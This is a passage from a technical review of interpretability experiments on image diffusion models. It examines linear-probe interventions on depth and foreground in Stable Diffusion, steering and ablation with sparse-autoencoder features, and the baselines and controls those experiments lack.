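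The same gap can occur between two layers of the denoising network. A probe finds one direction that predicts the property, but the next layer may depend on another direction or on none. Testing this requires an intervention, and even removing the probe's direction may be inconclusive. In the small sequence models studied in *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), a new probe could still read the property after such a removal. Ghorbani leaves open whether pushing MDM's activations along the fall-rate direction would make the generated jumps fall faster.

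## Depth and foreground in Stable Diffusion, from probe to intervention

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, trained linear probes for depth and foreground on Stable Diffusion, then used the same probes to change its images. They asked whether the model only reproduces regularities among pixels or forms some internal description of a three-dimensional scene, even though its training images came without depth data. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who wrote *From Seeds to Semantics*.)

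Chen and colleagues started this approach in the sense that they combined linear probes with interventions in a text-to-image diffusion model. Bau and colleagues had already switched units on and off in generative adversarial networks, and *Geometry-Free View Synthesis* (2021) had used linear probes to read depth from a transformer that draws a scene from a new viewpoint.

### Images, labels and probes

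The team generated 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 15 denoising steps, using a different prompt and starting noise for each. They discarded explicit images, visibly corrupted ones (about 10%) and pictures without depth, such as black-and-white comics. They also dropped images in which the labelling model found no main object. This left 617 images, 246 for training and 371 for testing. The results therefore apply to pictures that the labelling models can handle.

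Generated pictures have no true depth to measure, so two other networks supplied the labels. TRACER marks the most eye-catching object, which serves as the foreground. MiDaS estimates the relative depth of every pixel, with higher values for nearer regions.

The probes took their input from the output of self-attention layers, in which every grid position can draw information from every other. Stable Diffusion has 16 such layers, on grids from 8 × 8 to 64 × 64. Each probe made one prediction per grid position. The team enlarged these predictions to the full 512 × 512 pixels and compared them with the label. They trained a separate probe for every layer and step, 240 per property. Probes on convolutional layers, which combine only neighbouring positions, gave weaker results.

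They scored the foreground probes with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two masks share, divided by the sum of their areas. If one mask has 8 cells, the other has 12 and they share 6, Dice is 2 × 6 / (8 + 12) = 0.6. Identical masks score 1 and masks that don't overlap score 0. They scored the depth probes with the root mean squared error (RMSE), where lower is better.

### Probe scores and baselines

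Both scores improved steeply over the first five steps and then levelled off. The first row below gives averages for the upward path of the U-Net.

| What the probe reads | Dice, step 5 | Dice, step 15 | RMSE, step 5 | RMSE, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's denoising network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Self-attention layer of the image autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
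| Denoising network with random weights (best score) | | 0.30 | | 0.95 |

The autoencoder row tests whether the noisy latent already contains the information in an easily readable form. At step 5 it apparently doesn't. By step 15 the foreground is fairly readable from the latent too, so the late probe scores are less remarkable than the early ones.

The random network is a weaker baseline than its low score suggests. A mask that marks the whole picture as foreground has a Dice score of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of the picture that the object covers. This exceeds 0.30 when the object covers at least 18% of the picture. A probe trained to classify pixels tends to predict "background" when it has little information, which greatly lowers its Dice score.

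Chen and colleagues thought it unlikely that their probes had memorised where objects usually are, but they didn't run a control task to test this. Position is easy to read from Stable Diffusion's activations, as it is in SDXL Turbo. In *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies*, Loos and Linhardt (2025) later recovered position with over 90% accuracy from the lower blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5, including the 16 × 16 blocks on the upward path that Chen and colleagues probed. It is unclear how much of the 0.85 score could be explained by position alone.

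For another comparison, the team decoded the partly denoised latents into pictures and ran TRACER and MiDaS on them. A probe could outline the main object at step 2, when TRACER found nothing. Another probe result showed the layout of a hotel room at step 5, while MiDaS failed until step 11. But the decoded pictures still contained the noise. The network's estimate of the clean image, which Ghorbani used as a baseline for motion, would be blurred but far less noisy, and TRACER might have found the object in it much earlier.

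The early timing also appears in other models. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* shows activations from Stable Diffusion 2 in which outlines and layout appear while the latent is still noisy and then change little.

### Moving the foreground

To test whether the network uses this information, Chen and colleagues tried to move the main object in a picture without changing the prompt, the starting noise or the network's weights.

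1. Take TRACER's mask of the original picture and shift it by 90 to 120 pixels, both horizontally and vertically, in a random direction.
2. Start the generation again from the same noise. At a self-attention layer on the upward path, pause before the layer passes on its output.
3. Apply the probe for that layer and step, and measure how far its prediction is from the shifted mask.
4. Keep the probe fixed and adjust the activations by gradient descent until its prediction matches the shifted mask.
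5. Put the adjusted activations back and continue. Repeat this at all nine such layers in each of the first five steps, then let the last ten steps run without edits.
6. Run TRACER on the new picture and compute the Dice coefficient between its mask and the shifted mask.

Only step 6 tests the claim, because the optimisation forces the match in step 4. *Linear Probes Can Guide* (Wang, Morano and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "probe hacking" for edits that satisfy a probe without producing the corresponding change in the picture. The paper's generators work directly on the output of an image encoder, but the risk is the same here.

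For depth, the team shifted the whole depth map, filled the gaps with the values at its edge, and edited all 16 layers during the first three steps.

Each of the 371 test images had five shifted masks, which makes 1,855 interventions per property. For the foreground, the paper's text also gives 1,855, but a figure caption gives 1,851. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but four results could hardly affect the median.

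| Property | After the intervention (median) | Null baseline (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground, Dice (higher is better) | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Depth, RMSE (lower is better) | 0.63 | 1.02 |

The null baseline compares the shifted label with the label of the original picture, which gives the score an intervention would get if it changed nothing. One foreground mask is a shifted copy of the other, so a large object still overlaps its old position. A square object 320 pixels wide that moves 105 pixels right and 105 down overlaps its old position in a square of 215 × 215 pixels, which gives a Dice of 0.45. For an object 160 pixels wide, the Dice is only 0.12. Masks from unrelated pictures would also overlap by chance, with a Dice of about 0.40 if each covered a random 40% of the picture.

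In a smaller experiment, the team copied an object's depth map to another place in the scene and gradually increased the copy's distance. A second object appeared there and seemed to recede, becoming blurred in some pictures and smaller in one. The team had to edit each depth map by hand and didn't score these results.

### What the null baseline rules out

The gain from 0.46 to 0.69 is too large to attribute to the overlap that existed before the edit. General damage to the picture is also hard to accept as an explanation, because the direction of the shift was random and an edit that ignored the shifted mask could not systematically move objects towards it.

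How far the objects moved is less clear. For the square object 320 pixels wide, quite different outcomes give similar scores:

| New picture | Dice with the shifted mask |
|---|---|
| Object stays in place | 0.45 |
| Object moves half of the way | 0.70 |
| Object grows into a larger square that covers both places | 0.72 |
| Object moves all the way | 1.00 |

A median of 0.69 could mean that objects moved halfway, that they grew, or that they moved all the way but changed their outline. The published examples show objects that clearly moved, including a motorbike that follows the mask across the scene. Measuring the distance between the centres of the old and new masks would have shown whether these examples are typical.

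The null baseline also doesn't show whether the probe's direction matters. Each edit makes one change where the object should appear and another where it should vanish. Perhaps any strong disturbance with this spatial pattern would move the object. Applying the same pattern along random directions would test this, but Chen and colleagues report no such control. *From Edges to Depth* includes a random-direction control for a vision transformer, comparing the effect of removing the depth probe's direction with that of removing ten random directions.

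Position could also confound this intervention. If a foreground probe partly measures how central a position is, the edit may mark the new location as central, and later layers may draw the object there for that reason. The picture would change as predicted even though the direction encoded something other than foreground. Repeating the intervention with a probe for centrality would help distinguish the effects of centrality and foreground.

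### Activations the network may never produce

Ordinary generation might never produce the edited activations, because the optimisation only has to satisfy the probe, which it does at 45 combinations of layer and step. The team used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately. With a linear probe, this moves every entry of an activation by about the same amount, however small its weight in the probe, so the edit includes changes outside the probe's direction. If the weights are normally distributed, the cosine between the edit and that direction is about 0.80.

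Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions push activations away from their natural distribution. The shift is harmless if it lies in directions that later layers ignore, but misleading if it triggers a pathway that the network doesn't normally use and that happens to produce the expected output.

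An intervention's distance from natural activations may not reveal whether it worked through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions depended on them. Among interventions that gave the right answer, two standard distance measures were at best weak indicators of which had used a planted pathway, and on one task they did worse than chance. Interventions optimised for their effect on the output often used these pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, almost no successful interventions depended on individual units being outside their normal range.

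The foreground edits carry less of this risk in one respect, because Chen and colleagues optimised them for a chosen probe output, not for a particular picture. The published images also look ordinary, which suggests that the edits didn't do gross damage. But the paper doesn't compare the edited activations with natural ones. A more natural test would take activations from another run in which the object appears at the new location and copy over only their component along the probe's direction. The experiment is good evidence that these edits can control where the object appears, but weaker evidence that the network places objects this way without intervention.

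### Labels from the same model

TRACER labelled both the probe's training images and the pictures produced by the intervention. Although TRACER is independent of Stable Diffusion, it is not an independent check on the probe, which was trained to reproduce its labels. Suppose TRACER tends to pick the sharpest region of a picture. The probe would learn a direction for sharpness, the edit would sharpen the new location, and TRACER would label that location as foreground even if only the sharpness had changed. MiDaS raises the same problem for depth. The blur in the experiment with receding objects could be a sign of distance, or it could just be something that increases MiDaS's estimate of distance.

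The moving motorbike shows that the foreground result isn't purely a TRACER error. Still, scoring the new pictures with a second segmentation model, or asking people to mark the main object, would have removed most of the doubt with little extra work.

### Later work on scene geometry

Other researchers have confirmed that depth can be read from Stable Diffusion's internal features. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024) ranks Stable Diffusion a close second to the image encoder DINOv2 for depth and surface orientation. It also finds that the models it tested are poor at representing the same object consistently from different viewpoints, so a readable depth map for each picture may fall well short of a three-dimensional description of the scene.

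A successful probe doesn't guarantee a successful intervention either. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) explains one reason. Ordinary least squares divides each direction's covariance with the target by that direction's variance, so directions along which activations barely vary can receive huge weights. In a language model, editing the direction of such a probe for people's birth years had no more effect than doing nothing. Using a probe with a penalty on large weights roughly halved the error. The success of the foreground intervention is therefore more informative than a failure would have been, because a failure might have been due to the probe.

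*Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) avoids estimated labels by rendering scenes with two objects, so the camera's direction is known exactly. The centres of the objects stay at the same pixels while the camera moves. Linear probes on eight models recovered the direction to within a few degrees, but so did a small network that received only measurements of the objects' outlines and shadows. When the camera moved outside the range covered in training, the small network's error rose to 63°, while the error of the probes on seven of the models stayed between 6° and 8°. Chen and colleagues did not run a comparable test for depth, so their probes may have relied on simpler cues, such as how low in the picture something appears.

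Ding also intervened on PixArt-α, one of the eight models, to test whether later layers use the two-dimensional plane that encodes the camera's direction. Those layers carry the plane's information forward, but setting the plane to a new direction at every denoising step changed the objects and not the viewpoint. Low variance is unlikely to explain this, because the plane has as much variance as six of the strongest remaining directions combined. Foreground may be easier to control because it is a local property that can be edited one grid position at a time, whereas a new viewpoint requires consistent changes across the whole scene.

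## Steering tests: adding a feature while the image is generated

A label describes the content that activates a feature. An experimenter can test whether the feature also produces that content by adding its decoder direction to the activations during generation and checking whether the content appears in the image. The direction is fixed in advance, so this needs no optimisation, unlike the probe edits of Chen and colleagues. The experimenter chooses only where to add the direction and how strongly, and both choices affect how much a positive result proves.

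### Three ways to switch a feature on

Surkov and colleagues train each SAE on what a transformer block adds to the running representation of the image. If r is the representation that enters the block at some grid position and h is the block's addition, the block passes on r + h. They steer by changing h in one of three ways, where f is the feature's decoder direction:

| Operation | New value of h |
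|---|---|
| Add the direction in a chosen region | h + α · m · f |
| Scale the feature in proportion to its own activation | h + β · c · f |
| Switch on the feature alone, with an empty prompt | γ · k · μ · f |

Here m is 1 inside a region that the experimenter draws and 0 outside it, and c is the feature's coefficient at that position. μ is the feature's average coefficient where it is active, over 50,000 generated images, and k is the number of features the SAE allows per position. The experimenter sets the strength with α, β or γ.

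The toy SAE from the introduction shows how these operations differ. Its feature B has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), and k is 2. Suppose μ is 3 and B is active at one position but not at another.

| Operation | Position where B has a coefficient of 3 | Position where B is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1.88, 2.34) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Add in a region, α = 5 | (2, 4.88, 6.34) | (1, 3, 4) |
| Scale, β = 1 | (2, 3.68, 4.74) | (1, 0, 0) |
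| Switch on alone, γ = 1 | (0, 3.6, 4.8) | (0, 3.6, 4.8) |

Scaling a feature can show whether more of the feature gives more of the concept, but it has no effect where the feature is inactive. Adding the feature's direction in a chosen region can introduce the concept there, as Surkov and colleagues did when they used their tiger-texture feature on a pirate's face. Switching on only one feature removes everything else the block would have contributed. The factor k multiplies the feature's average active coefficient and is meant to make up for the other features' lost coefficients. Ordinary generation probably seldom produces a coefficient as large as the one set by k = 10.

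In all three cases the team adds the direction to the original activations or replaces them with it, and never passes edited coefficients through the decoder. Doing so would also change the picture through the SAE's reconstruction error. With k = 10, replacing the output of down.2.1 with its reconstruction, without adding a feature, changed pictures by an average LPIPS distance of 0.26.

Shabalin and colleagues steered FLUX by adding a feature's direction inside a rectangle of the image. They did this only in the first five of seven denoising steps, because steering at every step left visible artefacts. They show example pictures but give no score and no control. In the slides for their conference talk, Surkov and colleagues also present four edits (greenery, a collar, a new orientation and tiger texture) under the heading "Features are causal". Such examples establish that some features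 can produce what their labels describe, but not how many do or whether another direction would have worked as well.

### Steering under guidance

SDXL, unlike SDXL Turbo in its default setting, uses guidance, so a feature can be added in the prompted pass, the unprompted pass or both. When Surkov and colleagues added the tiger-texture feature in both passes, no tiger texture appeared, even at twice the strength of their other attempts. Adding it only in the prompted pass worked. Adding it in the prompted pass and subtracting it in the unprompted pass worked best, and they adopted this as their standard method for SDXL.

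They describe the two additions in the failed attempt as inhibiting each other. The guidance arithmetic from the introduction explains why, since an equal shift in both passes remains in the guided prediction but is not amplified. With the same example values (a guidance weight s of 5 and a shift of d per unit of the feature), the failed attempt moves the guided prediction by only 2d despite its double strength. Adding the feature to the prompted pass alone moves it by 5d, and the team's standard method moves it by 9d.

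The order matches what the team saw, and it suggests that the third method may have worked best simply because it produces the largest shift. Adding the feature only in the prompted pass at 1.8 times the strength would also give 9d, and comparing the methods at equal shifts would show whether the subtraction itself helps. One reason to prefer the prompted pass alone is that an SAE with a ReLU never assigns a negative coefficient, so subtracting a feature where it is inactive creates an activation that the SAE cannot represent.

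Raising the guidance weight s to make pictures follow the prompt more closely also increases the effect of a feature added in the prompted pass, even if its nominal strength stays the same.

### The empty-prompt score

Surkov and colleagues used the third operation to score the labelled block, down.2.1. They switched on each feature alone under an empty prompt and measured the CLIP similarity between the resulting pictures and the feature's label. The average was 0.19, compared with 0.21 for the images that activate the feature most. GPT-4o wrote the labels without seeing any of the steered pictures, so the procedure does not guarantee that the labels match them. The team takes the result as a sign of strong causal effects.

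Switching on the feature moves the score a little over halfway from that of random images (0.12) to that of images generated by asking for the content in words (0.25). These are the same reference points used for the labels.

But 0.12 is the score of ordinary pictures made from random captions, and a steered picture made with an empty prompt differs from those in more than the added feature, because the rest of the network also shapes it. With the starting noise that the team used in its case study, the empty prompt alone produces something like a painting of nature with a lot of green and brown, which may already match "Indoor plants and greenery" rather well. At a minimum, the baseline for each label should be its score on the unsteered empty-prompt picture.

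Even this doesn't account for effects that steering has regardless of the feature used, and such effects seem to exist. The team scored how closely each block's empty-prompt pictures matched the word "texture". Pictures from up.0.1 scored 0.20, compared with 0.18 for photographs of real textures and 0.13 for random images. This block's features concern light, shadow and colour as well as fur, so the texture-like look probably comes partly from forcing any one of them onto the whole grid. Pictures from up.0.0 scored 0.18, and there the team saw no connection between the steered pictures and the images that activate the features. If these blocks had labels, a label such as "Textiles and clothing materials" might score well even with the wrong feature switched on.

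A random direction of the same length would be one way to measure the common effect. Later layers may largely ignore a random direction, however, and then the baseline would be too easy to beat. The pictures made by other features of the same block are a stricter comparison. An invented example with three features shows what they can reveal:

| Feature switched on | "Sneakers" | "Wooden surfaces" | "Indoor plants" |
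|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Sneakers | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Wooden surfaces | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Indoor plants | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Each feature scores about 0.20 with its own label, well above 0.12. But on its own label, the sneaker feature scores 0.095 higher than the average of the other two features, while the margin is 0.04 for the wood feature and only 0.025 for the plant feature. The plant feature also scores just 0.01 higher than the unsteered picture, so there is hardly any evidence that it produces plants. An average of 0.19 over thousands of features could come from any mixture of these cases.

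This baseline would need no new pictures. Surkov and colleagues already have labels and steered pictures for the whole block, so they could score each picture against other features' labels as well as the label of the feature used to steer it. They could then report how often a picture matches its own feature's label better than, say, 99 others drawn at random. If a feature had no specific effect, this would happen about 1% of the time.

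### RIEBench: copying features from a pig to a bunny

An empty prompt is unusual for an image generator. Surkov and colleagues use ordinary prompts in their second steering test, RIEBench (representation-based image editing benchmark). They also choose features by comparing activations, so the test needs no labels.

One example uses the prompts "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and "a cute little pig with big eyes". The aim is to make the bunny picture more pig-like by copying features from the pig picture.

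1. Generate both pictures from the same starting noise with SDXL Turbo, in four steps, and record the features' coefficients in all four blocks.
2. Ask a segmentation model, grounded SAM2, to mark the pig in one picture and the bunny in the other.
3. Average each feature's coefficients inside each mask, over all positions and denoising steps, and rank the features by how much more they contribute to the pig than to the bunny.
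4. Generate the bunny picture again. Add the features at the top of the ranking where the pig was, with their original strengths and positions, and subtract those at the bottom where the bunny is.

The ranking uses each feature's share of the total activity in a mask:

score = c_pig / (sum of all c_pig) − c_bunny / (sum of all c_bunny)

Suppose that the coefficients add up to 40 for the pig and 50 for the bunny, and that three of the features behave as follows:

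| Feature | Pig | Bunny | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snout | 8 | 0 | 0.20 − 0 = 0.20 |
| Big eyes | 6 | 7.5 | 0.15 − 0.15 = 0 |
| Long ears | 0 | 10 | 0 − 0.20 = −0.20 |

The procedure adds the snout, subtracts the long ears and leaves the eyes unchanged because both animals have them. The published example shows a blend of the two animals.

The prompt pairs come from PIEBench, an existing benchmark for image editing. The nine categories are changing, adding or deleting an object and changing its content, pose, colour, material, background or style. The procedure varies somewhat by category. To turn a black raven white, for example, the team spread the white raven's average coefficients over the black one, because the two outlines don't match. The team started with 50 pairs per category and kept only those where the pictures showed what the prompts described and the masks were right. This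 left 296 of 450 pairs, between 20 and 47 per category. The results therefore hold for prompts that SDXL Turbo already follows.

Surkov and colleagues vary the number and strength of the copied features, and plot CLIP similarity to the pig prompt against LPIPS distance from the original bunny picture. They run two other methods on the same pairs. One copies neurons, of which each block has 51,200. The other, a steering baseline that uses no dictionary, adds the block's whole output from inside the pig mask and subtracts the whole output from inside the bunny mask.

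At a given LPIPS distance, SAE features reached a higher similarity than either alternative in every category except "delete object". But the team also calls the plain baseline "highly effective" and notes that SAE steering approaches it as more features are copied. At strength 1 this must happen, because the features, multiplied by their coefficients, add up to the block's output, apart from a constant and the SAE's reconstruction error. Copying all of them is therefore nearly the same as copying the output itself.

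The copied activations would move the picture towards a pig whether or not anyone had trained an SAE. The SAE's dictionary provides a way to sort the content of the activations, copy the part that differs between pig and bunny, and leave the rest. The better trade-off is evidence that this sorting is useful, and sorting by neurons works less well. The lead over the plain baseline is a little harder to judge because SAE steering has two settings to vary, the number of features and their strength, while the baseline has only strength. More settings give more chances of a good trade-off. This can't explain the lead over neurons, because the team varied both settings there too. A useful control would copy the same number of features, drawn at random from those active on the pig. If the top-ranked features did no better, the benefit would come from copying less rather than from copying the right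 features.

RIEBench also tests features in groups. In some settings the team copies 160 features at once, and a success for the group doesn't show that the one labelled "tiger texture" adds tiger texture. The test also provides little evidence about the labelled features, because the ranked selection rarely includes features from down.2.1, the only block with scored labels. Most of the selected features come from up.0.1 for changes of colour, material, background and style, and from up.0.0 for the other categories.

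Surkov and colleagues find the low count for down.2.1 surprising, given how strongly its features change pictures in their interactive tool. The count may be low because of how the prompts are paired. The two pictures start from the same noise and their prompts differ by a word or two, so the pictures may differ very little in composition, which this block seems to control. The count measures how much a feature's activity differs between the two pictures, whereas the tool shows how much a picture changes when someone adds the feature. Only the change shown in the tool is a causal effect, so a low count is weak evidence that a block matters little.

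### One feature per edit in D-Scope

Xu and colleagues come closer to testing individual features. Their D-Scope benchmark allows one feature per edit, selected by a text query without access to a picture of the desired result. It covers 100 target concepts, 20 each for colour, material, texture or pattern, local appearance, and local state or geometry. Typical edits turn a green dress red, a wooden chair into a metal one, or a closed umbrella into an open one. Each concept has ten source prompts, for a total of 1,000 cases. Five prompts don't specify the attribute ("a single rose"), and five specify a conflicting one ("a single closed rose bud").

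For each case, a segmentation model marks the object in the unedited picture. The team then generates the picture again with the same prompt and noise, and at every denoising step changes the activations inside the mask:

h′ = h + ρ · R · f

Here f has length 1, and R is the typical length of an activation at that layer and step, measured on 200 unedited pictures. With ρ = 0.2, the push is a fifth as long as a typical activation. Giving the strength as ρ rather than as an absolute number such as α makes it comparable between dictionaries and models.

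The target gain is the rise in SigLIP 2 similarity between the text, such as "red dress", and a crop of the picture around the object. The benchmark also measures how much the rest of the picture changes. For comparison, the team builds a dense reference direction using information that D-Scope doesn't have. They generate a second picture from a prompt that describes the edited scene, average the activations over the object in each picture, and take the difference between the two averages. This resembles the plain baseline in RIEBench, but with a single direction for the whole object. They also score the second picture.

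All gains below are multiplied by 1,000, and the percentages compare them with the dense reference. The SANA teacher is the slower model that SANA-Sprint was distilled from, and the team reuses the SANA-Sprint dictionaries for it.

| Method | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt, no steering | 37.9 | 36.4 | 39.3 |
| Dense reference direction | 38.8 | 29.0 | 34.8 |
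| Best dictionary, contrastive query | 33.4 (86%) | 22.6 (78%) | 30.0 (86%) |
| Average of 15 dictionaries, contrastive query | 30.6 (79%) | 19.9 (69%) | 28.4 (82%) |
| Average of 15 dictionaries, direct query | 21.8 (56%) | 17.9 (62%) | 19.8 (57%) |

It is impressive on its face that one entry out of 18,432 gets this close to a direction built from the desired result. But the figures of 86%, 78% and 86% come from the best of 15 dictionaries, which the team picked using the same cases. The averages are a better guide to what to expect from a new dictionary.

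Contrastive queries, which subtract "dress" from "red dress" before the search, beat direct ones in all 45 comparisons (15 dictionaries in three models). The average improvement was 40% on SANA-Sprint and 44% on the SANA teacher, but only 11% on Nitro-1-PixArt. It was particularly large in the two SANA models when the source prompt named a conflicting attribute. This fits the toy example, where the direct query returned a feature for dresses of any colour. Adding that feature changes little in a picture that already shows a dress. Single features were also better at changing colours and patterns than states and shapes, such as an open umbrella.

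Dead features also affected steering in the benchmark. In each model, the three dictionaries with the fewest searchable features steered worst. For L1 and JumpReLU dictionaries, mean-centring raised the gain in 22 of 24 comparisons. Beyond a certain number, however, more searchable features stopped helping. Among the other 12 dictionaries on Nitro-1-PixArt, those with more searchable features tended to steer worse. On SANA-Sprint, mean-centring brought nearly all TopK features into use but lowered the gain with contrastive queries from 32.1 to 31.7.

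### Choosing the best strength after the fact

For every case and every starting noise, Xu and colleagues try ten values of ρ, from 0.05 to 1.5, and keep the one with the highest target gain. They disclose this, but choosing the best of ten results means that even a direction with no relevant effect would get a positive gain.

Suppose a meaningless push raises the similarity score as often as it lowers it, with an average change of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If an experimenter makes ten independent tries and keeps the highest score, the average gain is about 1.5σ. Tries at ten different strengths are not independent, because a picture steered with ρ = 0.3 looks much like one steered with ρ = 0.4. If every pair of tries had a correlation of 0.8, the average gain would fall to about 0.7σ. It would not fall to zero, because the weakest push hardly changes the picture, so the experimenter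 nearly always has an option with a gain close to zero and can discard the harmful ones. Even choosing the better of no change and one random change yields 0.4σ on average.

The benchmark's results don't show how large σ is. If σ were 10 on the table's scale, the inflation would be about 15 with independent tries and 7 with a correlation of 0.8 between them. The lowest average gain of any dictionary is 13.8. Selection seems unlikely to explain the whole gain for the best dictionaries, but it could explain an appreciable part of it.

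Using more cases doesn't remove the upward bias, because every case has the same bias. The gains vary by less than 1 point between the three sets of starting noise, so they are precise, but they could still be inflated. The bias can also raise the percentages, because the dense reference gets the same ten tries. If 7 points of each gain were inflation, the SANA-Sprint average would be 23.6 out of 31.8, or 74% instead of 79%.

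In the table, the dense reference on SANA-Sprint scores slightly higher than the new prompt it is derived from (38.8 against 37.9). Selection could explain this, because the dense direction had ten tries for each starting noise and the new prompt had one. A strong push might also exaggerate the attribute beyond what the prompt specifies.

The comparison between contrastive and direct queries is more reliable than the absolute gains, since both kinds of query had ten tries. To measure the absolute gains more fairly, the team could choose the strength on one starting noise and measure the gain on the other two, using pictures it already has. Using a single strength for all cases would be stricter, and closer to how people would use a feature in practice.

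### SigLIP 2 as retriever, selector and judge

The same model, SigLIP 2, finds the feature, picks the strength and scores the result, so an error in SigLIP 2 can go unnoticed through all three stages. Suppose it rates any brown, glossy surface as a good match for "wooden table". The query then retrieves a feature whose image squares are brown and glossy, the feature makes the table brown and glossy, and the score rises even though the feature hasn't made the table wooden.

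Choosing the steering strength by SigLIP 2 score makes this worse, because the highest-scoring of ten versions of a table is also the most likely to contain whatever wrongly raises the score. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem, since they used TRACER both to label their training images and to judge the moved objects.

Using SigLIP 2 for both the queries and the scoring probably doesn't explain why contrastive queries do better. A direct query uses the same text vector as the scoring, so a quirk in how SigLIP 2 represents "red dress" should favour direct queries if it favours either. The shared model could more easily distort the size of the gains. To check this, people could judge a sample of the pictures, or CLIP could score them. DINOv3, which the team already uses to measure how coherent features are, can't read text, but it could compare each steered object with the one in the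 picture from the new prompt.

### The missing control

The D-Scope steering benchmark has no control with a random direction or a mismatched feature. The "no intervention" row in its table is zero by definition, because the gain is the difference from the unsteered picture. That row therefore doesn't measure how much selection or general disturbance would contribute to the gain.

The same paper does include mismatched features in a separate experiment on removing artistic styles, where the control applies the complete intervention for a different style. In the team's highlighted dictionary for SANA-Sprint, the right feature suppressed its style in 53.8% of pictures and a mismatched one in 3.5%; for Nitro-1-PixArt, the figures were 44.0% and 1.2%. These gaps are convincing, but the team chose the two dictionaries partly because their interventions left other styles intact, which makes a low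 control figure more likely. Without the control, an uncentred L1 dictionary on SANA-Sprint would have looked like one of the best, because the right feature suppressed its style in 89.0% of pictures, but the mismatched feature also suppressed that style in 49.5%.

Random baselines are fairly common in tests of what features respond to. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in the image encoder DINOv2 that respond to nearly all classes of some broader category, such as whales. They found 479 among 491,520 SAE features and 6 among the same number of random vectors. They tested only what the directions respond to, but a steering benchmark could also compare features with random vectors.

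For D-Scope, the most informative control would keep the prompt, noise, mask, ten strengths and selection rule, and replace only the feature. Each case would need three replacements:

| Replacement | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random direction of length 1 | Any push of this size, followed by selection, raises the score |
| Random live feature from the same dictionary | Any direction that the network commonly uses raises the score |
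| Feature retrieved for a near miss, such as "blue dress" | Any change of colour raises the score |

The near miss is the most demanding control. A blue feature may make a green dress look less green, and that alone could raise the score for "red dress". Because the control goes through the same selection, its gain already includes the inflation from that selection, and subtracting it would remove most of the bias. If the red feature gained 31 points on the "red dress" cases and the blue one 20, only 11 points would be evidence that the feature adds red. An evaluator other than SigLIP 2 would still have to confirm that the dress looks red. For the two one-step models, each replacement would require 30,000 pictures per dictionary (1,000 cases, ten strengths and three starting noises), as many as the original test of one retrieval method.

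## Ablation tests: removing a feature

Steering can show that a feature produces tiger stripes, but not that the generator relies on it, since the generator may make stripes another way. To test for reliance, an experimenter has to remove the feature on prompts that normally produce stripes, then check whether the stripes disappear and the rest of the picture stays the same.

### Three ways to remove a feature

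The experimenter can set the feature's coefficient to zero and pass the other coefficients through the SAE's decoder. Another way is to subtract the feature's contribution, which is its coefficient times its decoder direction, from the original activation. Projection ignores the coefficient and removes everything that lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (h · w) w

Here w is the direction, scaled to length 1. The toy SAE from the introduction shows how the results differ. For h = (2, 1.88, 2.34), feature B has a coefficient of 3, while D has a coefficient of zero because it wasn't in the top two.

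| Operation | Removing B | Removing D |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1.88, 2.34) | (2, 1.88, 2.34) |
| Set the coefficient to zero and decode | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 1.8, 2.4) |
| Subtract the contribution | (2, 0.08, −0.06) | (2, 1.88, 2.34) |
| Project the direction out | (2, 0.08, −0.06) | (2.40, 1.88, 1.80) |

Decoding changes the activation even when the removed feature was inactive, because the output lacks whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. This error alone can visibly alter a picture. The right comparison is therefore a picture made from the reconstruction with every coefficient intact. Another solution is to add the reconstruction error back after zeroing the coefficient, which gives the same result as subtracting the feature's contribution from the original activation.

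Subtracting a feature from an activation might damage the picture just because of the size of the change, whatever the feature represents. To control for this, the experimenter should also subtract the same amount along another direction, preferably that of a different feature active at the same positions.

Projection works for probe directions, which have no coefficients, but it also changes activations even where an SAE feature is inactive. In the example, projecting out D raises A's score from 2.00 to 2.40 and lowers B's from 3.00 to 2.57. The usual control is to project out a random direction, but an activation with 1,280 entries typically has less than 3% of its length along a random direction, so removing it changes very little. A fairer control uses directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along w.

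### When two features carry the same concept

Suppose two features, P and Q, each have a coefficient of 3 on tiger fur, and a later layer draws stripes wherever their sum is more than 2.

| Intervention | P | Q | Sum | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| Remove P | 0 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Remove Q | 3 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Push P to −5 | −5 | 3 | −2 | No |

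Removing either feature changes nothing, but the label "tiger texture" still fits both. Each is active on fur, and adding either one with a coefficient of 3 would put stripes on a plain sofa. The null result shows only that the network can make stripes without P.

Removing both features shows that the network needs at least one of them, but the experimenter first has to find the pair. With 64 active features at a position, there are 2,016 possible pairs, and a concept could have three or more features. The experimenter could reasonably start with the features whose activation maps overlap most with P's. The control would remove the same number of other active features.

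Setting P to −5 also makes the stripes vanish, because it cancels Q's contribution. The picture looks the same as after a successful removal, even though the network can produce the stripes without P.

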